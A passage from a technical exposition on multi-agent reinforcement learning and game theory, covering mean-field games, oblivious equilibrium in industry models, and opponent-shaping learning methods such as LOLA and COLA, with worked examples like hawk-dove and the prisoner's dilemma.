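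Bounds of this type are often pessimistic. Guo and colleagues' bound on $\alpha$ for teams whose members differ slightly in their rewards also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but when they estimated $\alpha$ numerically for a three-agent team, it grew much more slowly as the discount factor rose. In a model small enough to solve, computing the promised value, the earned value and the deviation gain is better than bounding them. With neural-network policies, the deviation gain can only be estimated.

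### Large populations

In a large population one agent usually has little influence, and it is tempting to conclude that treating the others as benign does little harm. Suppose that $k = c/N$ for some constant $c$, so that each agent's influence shrinks in proportion to the size of the population. The bound on the deviation gain becomes

$$\frac{2dc}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{m}{N}.$$

The bound depends on $m/N$, the share of the population made up of strategic rivals. If five agents are strategic, the bound falls towards zero as the population grows, but it hardly changes if everyone is strategic.

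We can see this by changing the shared resource so that each agent that takes from it adds $0.5/N$ to the probability of depletion. With five agents, the game is the same as before.

| Agents | Promised | Earned if all are strategic | Earned if five are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.19 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 50 | 19.68 | 11.00 | 18.49 |
| 500 | 19.97 | 11.00 | 19.84 |

When all agents are strategic, the forecast gets worse as the population grows. A lone taker among 499 restrained agents would hardly affect the resource, so the forecast approaches 20. But 500 takers deplete it with probability 0.5 per step, the same as five takers in the small game. With only five strategic agents among 500, the forecast error and the sharper bound are both 0.13 to two decimal places.

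Other methods do benefit from a large number of agents alone. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied games in which the next state depends on a weighted average of everyone's actions. One of their examples is a common resource that is either good or degraded, where heavier average use makes degradation more likely and recovery less likely. They proved that in these games two standard kinds of learning algorithm come within an error proportional to $1/N$ of a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. In general games, the long-run behaviour of these algorithms may be far from any stationary equilibrium. For example, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and average use changes the transition probabilities by up to 0.5 but keeps them between 0.1 and 0.9. By their formula, an agent can then gain at most about $3.2/N$ per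 step by deviating, or 0.064 with 50 agents.

D'Andrea and Light's learners adjust to what the others actually do, so the remaining error comes from each agent's individual influence, which shrinks as the population grows. Agents that assume the others are non-strategic leave out the combined effect of all the strategic ones, and that effect shrinks only if the share of strategic agents does.

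## Giving every agent the same policy, and replacing rivals by an average

Giving every strategic agent the same policy is reasonable when the agents are interchangeable, because such a game always has an equilibrium in which they all use one policy. The benign-rivals approximation usually gives them a different policy from the equilibrium one. An equilibrium policy must be a best response when the other agents use it too, so it is harder to find than a best response to fixed rivals. In a large population, the modeller can look for it by having each agent respond to the average of the others, then checking that these responses produce that average.

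### Symmetric games and symmetric equilibrium

A one-shot game is symmetric if all agents have the same actions and the same payoff function, and an agent's payoff depends on how many rivals take each action but not on which rivals take it. A symmetric equilibrium is an equilibrium in which every agent uses the same policy. A shared policy $\pi^*$ is a symmetric equilibrium exactly when $\pi^* \in BR(\pi^*)$, whereas the approximation only requires that $\pi^1 \in BR(\pi^0)$.

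John Nash proved that every symmetric game with finitely many agents and actions has a symmetric equilibrium if the agents may randomise. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) presents this theorem alongside a result by Cheng and colleagues that a symmetric game with two actions per agent always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, though the agents may have to choose different actions. With three actions, such an equilibrium may not exist, as in rock-paper-scissors.

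Agents who choose a quantity, such as how much to produce, have infinitely many actions. According to *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games* (2022), a symmetric game of this kind has a symmetric equilibrium if all agents choose from the same compact set (such as a closed interval) and each agent's cost is continuous in everyone's choices and convex in the agent's own choice. The output game meets these conditions if we cap each firm's output.

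Nash's shift towards profitable actions shows why the finite theorem is true. If all agents start from the same policy, they have the same gains and shift by the same amount, so they still share a policy. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a shared policy that the shift leaves unchanged, which is therefore an equilibrium. *A new proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2010) reaches the same conclusion without a fixed point theorem. Computing a symmetric equilibrium is still hard in general, because any two-agent game can be turned into a symmetric one whose symmetric equilibria give an equilibrium of the original.

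In a Markov game, symmetry has to cover the transitions as well as the rewards. Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, distinguish several meanings of symmetry for two agents with exactly opposed rewards. In one, the agents' rewards in each state swap whenever they swap actions, but the transitions may still treat the agents differently. In another, the agents' total rewards swap whenever they swap policies. Ablin and Cohen prove that if this holds even for policies that depend on history, neither agent can affect the total reward after the first step. For general rewards, a symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium exists if the rewards and transitions stay the same when the agents exchange names, because Nash's shift then maps a shared policy to another shared policy.

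### Hawk-dove

In hawk-dove, two agents contest a resource, and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). The payoffs are:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the benign policy is dove, the best response is hawk, with a forecast value of 2. When both agents play hawk, each earns −1, so the forecast error is 3. Either could get 0 by switching to dove, so the deviation gain is 1.

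Repeating the procedure doesn't help. The best response to a hawk is a dove, and two doves again have a deviation gain of 1 each, because either could get 2 by playing hawk. The only deterministic policies are hawk and dove, so a solver that returns deterministic policies can never produce one that is an equilibrium when both agents use it.

To find one that does, let the rival play hawk with probability $p$. Playing hawk earns $-p + 2(1-p) = 2-3p$, and playing dove earns $1-p$. An agent randomises only if the two are equal, which gives $p = 1/2$. At the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore plays hawk half the time and earns 0.5. The game also has two equilibria in which one agent plays hawk and the other plays dove. In these the hawk earns the promised value of 2, but the agents would need some way to settle which of them plays hawk.

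Now suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs, and 50 of them always play hawk while the other 50 always play dove. A hawk earns 0.515 on average and would earn 0.505 as a dove. A dove earns 0.495 and would earn 0.485 as a hawk. No agent gains by switching, even though none of them randomises. To choose its best action, each agent needs to know only the share of hawks among the others. Methods for large populations are based on this idea.

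### Responding to the distribution of the others

A mean-field game models a very large number of interchangeable agents, each responding to the distribution of the others rather than to particular rivals. Lasry and Lions, and separately Huang and colleagues, introduced these games in the 2000s. Each agent has its own state $s$, such as a firm's stock or a taxi's position, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of the population in that state. An agent's reward $R(s,a,\mu)$ and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a,\mu)$ depend on its own state and action and on $\mu$. A single agent is too small to change $\mu$, so with $\mu$ fixed it faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

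Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, define a stationary equilibrium as a distribution $\mu^*$ and a policy $\pi^*$ that meet two conditions. Optimality requires that $\pi^*$ be a best response when the distribution stays at $\mu^*$. Stability requires that the distribution reproduce itself when everyone follows $\pi^*$:

$$\mu^*(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mu^*(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\mu^*).$$

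The benign-rivals approximation meets only the optimality condition. It takes the distribution that benign agents would generate, finds a best response, and never asks what distribution the response would generate. A consistency loop adds the missing check:

1. Guess the distribution.
2. Compute a best response to it.
3. Compute the distribution that results if every strategic agent uses that response.
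4. If this differs from the guess, revise the guess and return to step 2.

The benign-rivals approximation stops after step 2 of the first round. In the large version of the shared resource, its forecast is nearly 20. Step 3 counts every agent as a taker, so the forecast falls to 11. Taking is still the best response, so the loop stops. If only 1% of agents are strategic, step 3 counts 1% as takers and the forecast is 19.84. Both figures match what strategic agents earn when there are 500 agents. The loop therefore includes the combined effect of the strategic agents, which the benign assumption leaves out.

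The loop may also fail to converge. Take a large market in which the price is 1 minus the firms' average output, and producing $q$ costs a firm $q^2/2$. A firm that takes the price $p$ as given earns $pq - q^2/2$, so it produces $q = p$ and earns $p^2/2$. The firms' joint profit is highest when each produces a quota of 1/3. If its rivals keep to the quota, the price is 2/3, so a firm produces 2/3 and expects to earn 2/9. If all firms do this, the price falls to 1/3 and they earn nothing. The best response to that price is to produce 1/3, so the guesses of average output alternate between 1/3 and 2/3. At the equilibrium, output and price are both 1/2 and each firm earns 1/8.

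Responding to the average of all past guesses, a method called fictitious play, stops the alternation, as it did in the output game with three firms. *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents* (Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote, 2018) used a variant in which each agent observes only its own state and rewards. The variant converged to equilibrium policies in problems from economics and control theory with thousands of agents. The paper's uniqueness result relies on strict monotonicity, a condition from Lasry and Lions which means roughly that agents prefer to have fewer others in their own state. Firms that share a market or radio users who share a frequency usually meet this condition, but people who like to follow a crowd do not.

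Without such a condition, finding a fixed point can still be hard after averaging over rivals. Yardim and colleagues prove that solving mean-field games is PPAD-complete in general, even if agents affect one another's rewards but not transitions. Many efficient methods for stationary games add a penalty that pushes agents towards random choices, which makes the loop converge but changes the equilibrium it finds.

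### Firms that ignore their rivals' current state

Economists have developed a similar method for industries. In their models, each firm can invest to raise its quality level, with partly random results. Unprofitable firms leave and new ones enter. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each firm's investment depends on the current quality of every rival. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, calculate that storing such a policy for 20 firms and 40 quality levels would take more than 20 million gigabytes.

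They proposed oblivious equilibrium instead. Each firm bases its decisions on its own quality and the long-run average number of firms at each quality level, ignoring its rivals' current quality levels. The computation grows with the number of quality levels but not with the number of firms, so the equilibrium is easy to compute even for an industry with thousands of firms.

The long-run average has to follow from the firms' decisions. If firms enter at rate $\lambda$, the expected number at quality level $x$ is $\lambda$ times the expected time a firm spends there during its life. If two firms enter each year and each spends an average of three years at level 5, the industry has six firms at that level on average. An oblivious equilibrium is a policy and an entry rate such that the policy is optimal given the long-run average they produce, and the expected profit from entering equals the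 cost of entry, unless no firm enters.

Weintraub and colleagues measure the error as the amount one firm would gain if it alone tracked its rivals' current qualities, averaged over the industry states that occur in the long run. This test is weaker than Markov perfect equilibrium, which must hold from every state, because it allows firms to decide badly in states that rarely occur.

They prove that the average gain tends to zero as the market grows if the distribution of firm sizes has a light tail, so that no firm is dominant. A large number of firms is not enough, since a software company that ignored Microsoft's position would do badly however many small competitors there were. In a standard model of consumer choice with price competition, the condition holds if the average firm size stays bounded as the market grows.

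Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, trace the light tail to diminishing returns. If each further improvement in quality or year of experience adds less than the last, firms stop growing, the market stays fragmented, and the approximation becomes accurate as the number of firms rises. With increasing returns, leading firms tend to get further ahead. A firm may want to grow without limit, and an equilibrium based on averages may not exist.

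These results concern the limit, and accuracy in a given industry varies a great deal. Weintraub and colleagues report one example in which the approximation works well although the four largest firms hold almost the whole market, and another in which it needs more than a thousand firms. In an earlier version of the paper, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005) found useful approximations for industries with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. The number of firms is therefore a poor guide to accuracy by itself. Weintraub and colleagues also provide bounds that a researcher can compute for a particular model.

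### How the error falls with the number of agents

Replacing rivals by an average is inexact in a finite population because each agent ignores its own influence on the average, and because the actual distribution of the other agents varies by chance around the predicted one.

The large market shows the effect of influence alone, because nothing in it is random. If $N$ firms each produce 1/2, each earns 1/8. A firm that took account of its own effect on the price would produce slightly less and gain

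$$\frac{1}{8N(N+2)}.$$

This is 12.5% of its profit with two firms, 0.8% with ten and 0.01% with a hundred.

Chance errors shrink more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If 100 agents each toss a coin to choose hawk or dove, the share of hawks typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, the difference is about 0.5 points. In a game with states, a chance imbalance also carries over to the next step and may grow. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which a difference between two population distributions can grow in one step when the agents use the same policy. Yardim and colleagues derive upper bounds on the deviation gain of a mean-field policy in an $N$-agent game, and lower bounds for the worst games. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that rewards and transitions change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution.

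| Game | Further condition | Deviation gain, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ steps | None | At most $H^2(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1})/\sqrt{N}$ |
| $H$ steps, worst case | $N$ well below $2^H$ | At least $H$ |
| Endless, discounted | $L \le 1$ | At most $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt{N}\big)$ |
| Endless, worst case | None | At least $N^{\log_2 \gamma}$ |

They also list an earlier bound of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for games without states. In the other cases, the number of agents needed depends heavily on the growth factor. Suppose $H = 10$ and we want a deviation gain of at most 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. Ignoring constants, the upper bound guarantees this with about 40,000 agents if $L = 0.5$, a million if $L = 1$ and ten billion if $L = 2$.

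The requirement can be so large because small chance imbalances can grow. Suppose people prefer whichever of two towns is bigger, and the mean-field prediction is an even split. Among a million people, chance produces an imbalance of about one in a thousand. If the imbalance doubles at every step, almost everyone lives in one town after ten steps, and a policy based on an even split is useless from then on. Delaying this by each extra step requires four times as many people.

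In infinite-horizon games, the worst-case lower bound on the error depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Halving an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ takes four times as many agents, but halving the worst-case lower bound takes 96 times as many for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $6 \times 10^{20}$ times as many for $\gamma = 0.99$. The lower bounds come from games chosen to be bad, so a typical game may not need so many agents, but a large population alone is not a sufficient reason to trust a mean-field policy.

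### Agents who are only roughly alike

Real agents are seldom exactly interchangeable. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from any game with $N$ agents and build a symmetric one by averaging the rewards and transitions over all the agents and over all ways of exchanging their rivals. Two numbers measure how far the original game is from this average. The largest difference in any agent's transition probabilities is $\alpha$, and the largest difference in any agent's reward is $\beta$. If every agent in the original game uses a mean-field equilibrium policy of the averaged game, the deviation gain is at most of order

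$$\frac{H^2 \Lambda}{\sqrt{N}} + \alpha H^2 \Lambda + \beta H, \qquad \Lambda = 1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}.$$

Only the leading term falls as the population grows. With $H = 10$ and $L = 1$, the factor on $\alpha$ is 1,000 and the factor on $\beta$ is 10, so differences in how agents move between states matter far more than differences in their rewards. A small difference in movement can also grow from step to step, just as a chance imbalance can.

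Yardim and He tested shared policies on three simulated games whose agents differed somewhat in their preferences or characteristics: a version of rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 agents, an epidemic in which 1,000 people choose whether to isolate, and a fleet of 1,000 taxis serving a grid. For comparison, they trained a separate policy for each agent. Separate policies avoid the error of treating different agents as alike, but in the rock-paper-scissors and epidemic games they had difficulty converging, while the shared policy quickly reached a low deviation gain. Training with the shared policy was 60% faster in those two games and more than 95% faster in the taxi game.

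The shared policy earned higher average rewards in the taxi experiment, but that is not evidence that an agent would gain little by deviating from it. The epidemic experiment is better evidence, and its results were better than the theory would suggest. With $\alpha \approx 0.1$ and $H = 20$, the $\alpha$ term is at least 40 before the unknown constant, though no agent can earn more than 20 in total.

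Another way to handle differences between agents is to divide them into groups and give each group its own average. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, prove that the average deviation gain of the resulting policies is at most the sum of the deviation gain within the mean-field model, an error from the finite size of the groups, and an error from the differences within them. Using more groups usually reduces the differences within each group but makes the groups smaller, which increases the effect of chance.

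The bound limits only the average gain, so a few agents can still gain a lot. For example, if one of 1,000 agents gains 10 and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.01. The bound also averages the differences in rewards across agents, but it uses the largest difference in transitions for any agent.

Cont and Hu work through the choice of groups for firms that decide how much to produce and how much raw material to store. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the firms pay one price for the material and the rest pay another. Separating the two types multiplies the error from finite size by $\sqrt{f} + \sqrt{1-f}$, which is at most 1.41. Treating them as one type adds an error proportional to $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ times the price difference, and this does not shrink as the number of firms grows. Two groups are therefore certain to give the smaller bound once the number of firms exceeds a threshold proportional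 to

$$\frac{1}{f(1-f)\,(\text{price difference})^2}.$$

Doubling the price difference cuts the threshold to a quarter, and a 90:10 mix has a threshold 2.8 times that of an even mix. These are algebraic comparisons of upper bounds, without simulations, so a different grouping could have smaller actual errors. For a fixed number of groups in a large population, Cont and Hu show that the best division under their bound is essentially the one that K-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar agents, finds.

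### When an average is a poor substitute

When there are few agents, each has a large influence, and its rivals' current states are useful to know. If there are two fishing fleets, each has only one rival, and ignoring that rival's current catch makes little sense. Small groups can also sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Weintraub and colleagues note that oblivious equilibrium cannot reproduce this kind of tacit collusion, because the threats concern states that the firms rarely or never reach.

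Sometimes an agent needs to know only the total of its rivals' actions, even in a small group. In an electricity market, for example, the price may depend only on total demand. Mu, Chen and Jia (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, let each agent use the observed total to work out what every action would have earned it. In a simulated power grid, their method reached smaller deviation gains than earlier learning methods. However, they point out that the total is enough to work out the current reward but not necessarily later ones, because the next state may depend on which agent did what.

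Replacing rivals by an average can fail in a population of any size if one agent is dominant. If one firm supplies half the market, its good and bad years do not average out against those of a thousand small firms. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that many industries have this structure, with a few leaders and a large fringe. It also identifies common shocks, such as a fall in demand, as a problem because they move the average itself. Ifrach and Weintraub's moment-based Markov equilibrium (2017) lets firms track the leaders individually and summarise the fringe by a few statistics. This keeps more of the relevant information, but guarantees are harder to obtain. Weintraub and colleagues considered using summary statistics in 2008 but could not prove that the result would be close to a Markov perfect equilibrium.

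Strong local interaction has a similar effect, because an agent who deals with three neighbours has three rivals however large the population is. If each neighbour tosses a coin between hawk and dove, all three are hawks one time in eight, and adding distant agents does not change that. Yardim and He's guarantee still applies to such games, but it can be too weak to be useful. It depends on how sharply the averaged game's transitions respond to the distribution, and their bound on this sensitivity is proportional to $N$ times the largest effect that one agent can have on another. If that effect is $1/N$, the product stays at 1, but if it stays at 0.1, as it might for two cars at a junction, the product is 100 with 1,000 agents and 1,000 with 10,000.

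## Treating the other agents as naive learners

So far, one agent has worked out its best reply to rivals with fixed policies, but rivals often change their policies too. Firms retune their pricing software as sales come in, and in multi-agent reinforcement learning all the agents usually train at the same time. The simplest way to handle this is for an agent to treat its rivals' current policies as fixed, improve a little against them, and repeat with their next policies. An agent that learns this way is a naive learner. When every agent does so, they are doing a form of the independent learning described earlier.

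Each agent's model of its rivals is more up to date than a benign policy chosen in advance, but its predictions of what they will do next are still wrong because the rivals are learning too.

### When every agent learns at once

Suppose agent $i$'s policy depends on some parameters $\theta_i$, such as probabilities or the weights of a neural network. With two agents, the naive learner's update for agent 1 is

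$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the gradient is the direction in which agent 1's value rises fastest if $\theta_2$ stays put. If agent 2 really did stay put, small steps would take agent 1 to a policy that no small change could improve. If agent 2 updates as well, agent 1's decision process changes after every step. The usual name for this is non-stationarity, and the guarantees for single-agent learning do not cover it.

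Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, give a very small example of the damage. It amounts to matching pennies. Let $x$ be the amount by which agent 1's probability of showing heads exceeds one half, and $y$ the same for agent 2. Up to a constant factor, agent 1 earns $xy$ and agent 2 earns $-xy$, and the equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. One naive step takes the agents from $(x, y)$ to $(x + \alpha y,\; y - \alpha x)$, and the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

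$$(x+\alpha y)^2 + (y-\alpha x)^2 = (1+\alpha^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

So the agents circle the equilibrium and move away from it at every step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the distance doubles about every 139 steps. A smaller step size slows the divergence but never reverses it.

In other games, independent learning converges, but to a poor outcome. The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If agents can condition on the previous round, both playing tit-for-tat is an equilibrium worth −1 per round to each, but naive learners seldom reach it. With $\gamma = 0.96$, an extra act of cooperation is worthwhile only if it raises the other agent's chance of cooperating next time by at least $1/(2 \times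 0.96)$, or 52 percentage points. If an agent reacts only to the other's last move, and we draw its probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection at random, it is that responsive about one time in nine. Most pairs therefore start with an incentive to defect, and learning moves them further toward defection.

### Learning that anticipates the rival's learning

An agent could instead take account of its effect on what the rival learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind, known as LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its rival is a naive learner about to take one step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, where $\eta$ is the rival's assumed step size. It then improves its value after that step instead of its current value:

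$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \;\approx\; V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

The rival's step depends on $\theta_1$, because the rival learns from what agent 1 does. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big)\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1.$$

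Without the last term this is naive learning with step size $\delta$. The last term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from each change in its rival's policy by how far agent 1's own parameters can steer the rival towards that change. (Differentiating the expansion gives one more term, because $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ also depends on $\theta_1$. Foerster and colleagues dropped it.)

In matching pennies with both step sizes equal to $\alpha$, the last term is $-\alpha^2 x$ for agent 1 and $-\alpha^2 y$ for agent 2. If an agent plays heads more than half the time, its rival learns to exploit this, so the term moves the agent back towards the equilibrium. The squared distance from the equilibrium now changes by a factor of $1 - \alpha^2 + \alpha^4$ per step, which is about 0.99 for $\alpha = 0.1$, so the agents converge.

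In the prisoner's dilemma, the term pushes agent 1 towards tit-for-tat, because agent 1 gains a lot when its rival cooperates, and the rival learns to cooperate if agent 1 returns cooperation and punishes defection. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents that remembered one round and could compute their gradients exactly. The naive pairs averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost permanent defection. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, and their policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium 98.8% of the time and naive learners never did.

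They also paired agents that used different learning rules. "Second-order LOLA" here means an agent that assumes its rival is an ordinary LOLA agent. The table gives the average payoff per round to the agent named on the left.

| | Rival is naive | Rival uses LOLA | Rival uses second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

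We can read this as a game in which each agent chooses a learning rule. Two naive learners are not at an equilibrium, because either would gain 0.71 per round by switching to LOLA. Two LOLA agents are at an equilibrium if these three rules are the only ones available. A naive learner does better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, although the LOLA agent gets the higher payoff.

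These results assume that each agent knows the other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues dropped that assumption in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains one point for any coin it takes and loses two when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. Naive learners took every coin they could. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from play.

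### Two agents that each take the other to be naive

A LOLA agent assumes that its rival is a naive learner, so if both agents use LOLA, both are wrong. The same contradiction arises when a modeller computes a best response to benign rivals and assigns it to every agent. In the terms of the level-k model, each agent is one level above the learner it expects to meet.

The error does no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, since tit-for-tat is also a good reply to tit-for-tat. Letcher and colleagues constructed a game in which it hurts both agents. Two riders face opposite ways on a tandem and push with forces $x$ and $y$, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. Each wants the forces to cancel but finds it easier to pedal forwards, so their losses, which they try to make small, are

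$$L_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

Naive learners with a small step size stop when $x + y = 1$, where neither rider can gain by changing its force alone. The two losses then add up to zero. LOLA agents can stop only where

$$x + y = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha},$$

which is 4/3 for $\alpha = 0.1$. If the riders push equally, each has a loss of 4/9 instead of 0, and each could cut its loss to 1/3 by easing off alone. Each rider pushes too hard because it expects the other to give way. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. They state that LOLA's total force exceeds 1 for every positive step size, but the formula gives this only for step sizes below 1/4. Above that, LOLA agents that do not start exactly at the balance point move away from it without limit.

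Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, mixes LOLA with an older method called LookAhead. A LookAhead agent also predicts the rival's next step, but doesn't try to influence it. This removes the arrogance and the incentive to reciprocate, so LookAhead agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping adds LOLA's shaping term to the LookAhead step with a weight $p$ between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 when the two terms broadly agree. The algorithm lowers it when the shaping term would turn the agent against the LookAhead direction, and shrinks it towards zero near points where naive learners would stop.

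Letcher and colleagues proved that this method converges to stable fixed points of the game if the steps are small enough and the agents start near enough to one. In 300 training runs on each game, it matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and reduced the average loss in the tandem game to 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA. The method still wrongly assumes that the rival is a naive learner, but it limits the damage this causes.

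### Making the assumptions agree

Second-order LOLA assumes that the other agent uses LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes that it uses second-order LOLA, and so on. If the updates converged as the order increased, two agents using the limiting update would be right about each other. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) showed that the updates may not converge. In the tandem game with $\alpha = 1$, each rider's order-$n$ update is $2^{n+2} - 2(1+x+y)$, which roughly doubles with every order.

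Their method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, skips the regress and looks directly for a pair of updates $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are each correct given the other:

$$f_1 = -\alpha \nabla_{\theta_1} L_1(\theta_1,\, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha \nabla_{\theta_2} L_2(\theta_1 + f_1,\, \theta_2).$$

Two neural networks represent the updates and are trained to reduce the difference between the two sides of these equations over a range of policies. In the tandem game with $\alpha = 1$, the remaining inconsistency was about $10^{-14}$, compared with 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA.

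Consistency makes learning more stable. Willi and colleagues proved that in the $\pm xy$ game LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping diverge for any step size above 1, while every linear solution of the consistency equations converges at any step size, and faster at larger ones. We can solve the equations by hand here. The squared distance from the equilibrium changes at each step by these factors, where LOLA is the original version:

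| Step size | Naive | LOLA | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 0.06 |

Making the agents' assumptions consistent did not remove the arrogant behavior, which researchers had blamed on contradictions between those assumptions. Willi and colleagues proved that in the tandem game with $\alpha = 1$, some consistent pair of updates moves the riders away from every point where naive learners would stop. The problem also occurs with $\alpha = 0.1$, where one consistent solution settles at a total force of about 1.17. Riders who push equally then each lose 0.2, which is less than LOLA's 0.44 but more than 0. Both riders predict each other correctly, but they still push too hard because each gains from making the other yield.

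In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA's updates remained noticeably inconsistent. With a step size of 0.03, every method ended in defection. With a step size of 1, COLA found a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat, and its total payoff was close to the best possible. COLA was also the only method that consistently learned an even split in a game where one agent proposes how to divide $10 and the other can reject the proposal, though again only at large step sizes. The experiments covered small two-agent games, and Willi and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

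### Extortion

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole learning process as one long game in which each move is a complete episode of the original game. The agent chooses a policy for the next episode, the rival updates its own policy by whatever method it uses, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward over all the episodes. The rival's current policy becomes part of the state, as tit-for-tat's memory of the last move did earlier. The agent therefore needs no formula for how its rival learns, and it can plan over 100 learning steps, whereas LOLA anticipates only one.

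Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, this agent discovered extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. For the payoffs above, one such strategy is to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the rival cooperates and always defect after the rival defects. Each time the rival cooperates, it loses 1 in that round and gains $2 \times 5/7 \approx 1.43$ on average in the next, so a naive learner gradually learns to cooperate every time. In the long run the learner earns −1.57 per round, more than it would under mutual defection, and the extorter earns −0.71, more than it would under mutual cooperation.

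Lu and colleagues also found that their agent could exploit LOLA, so two LOLA agents are no longer at an equilibrium once this method is available. They then trained the agent against only naive rivals at first, gradually replacing them with copies of the agent. The copies ended up cooperating and scored higher than LOLA agents do against each other.

### A naive learner meets a strategic one

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, worked out how much a strategic agent can gain if it knows exactly how its rival learns, when the rival uses Q-learning, one of the most common learning methods. Two or three agents repeatedly play a game with one state. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action earns. After each play, it moves the chosen action's estimate 5% of the way towards the payoff it received, and it nearly always picks the action with the higher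 estimate.

The strategic agent knows the payoffs and the learning rule and sees every move, so it can calculate the learner's estimates. The learner's next move depends only on these estimates, so treating them as the state turns the strategic agent's problem into a Markov decision process. The estimates are continuous, so Arslantas and colleagues divided their range into 100 intervals and solved the resulting finite problem.

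In the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When the strategic agent replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% and the strategic agent's value rose from 0.104 to 0.205. This is possible because a Q-learner updates its estimate for an action only when it plays that action. The strategic agent can defect against a cooperating learner until the learner is close to switching to defection, then cooperate long enough to restore the learner's estimate for cooperation.

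The strategic agent in that study knows everything about its rival, but an agent may need very little information to gain by deviating. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, consider learners that each see only their own actions and payoffs. Some learning rules for such agents lead a group to the outcome with the highest total payoff, provided that every agent follows the rule. Shah and Marden proved that if a rule does this in every finite game where each group of agents can affect some agent outside it, then in at least one of those games some agent gains by switching to a different rule.

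In the proof, one agent runs the same rule as the others but gives it false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma below, agent 1 replaces its payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 with 0.9, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.

| Actions (agent 1, agent 2) | True payoffs | True total | Total with agent 1's false payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
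| Defect, cooperate | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Defect, defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.21 |

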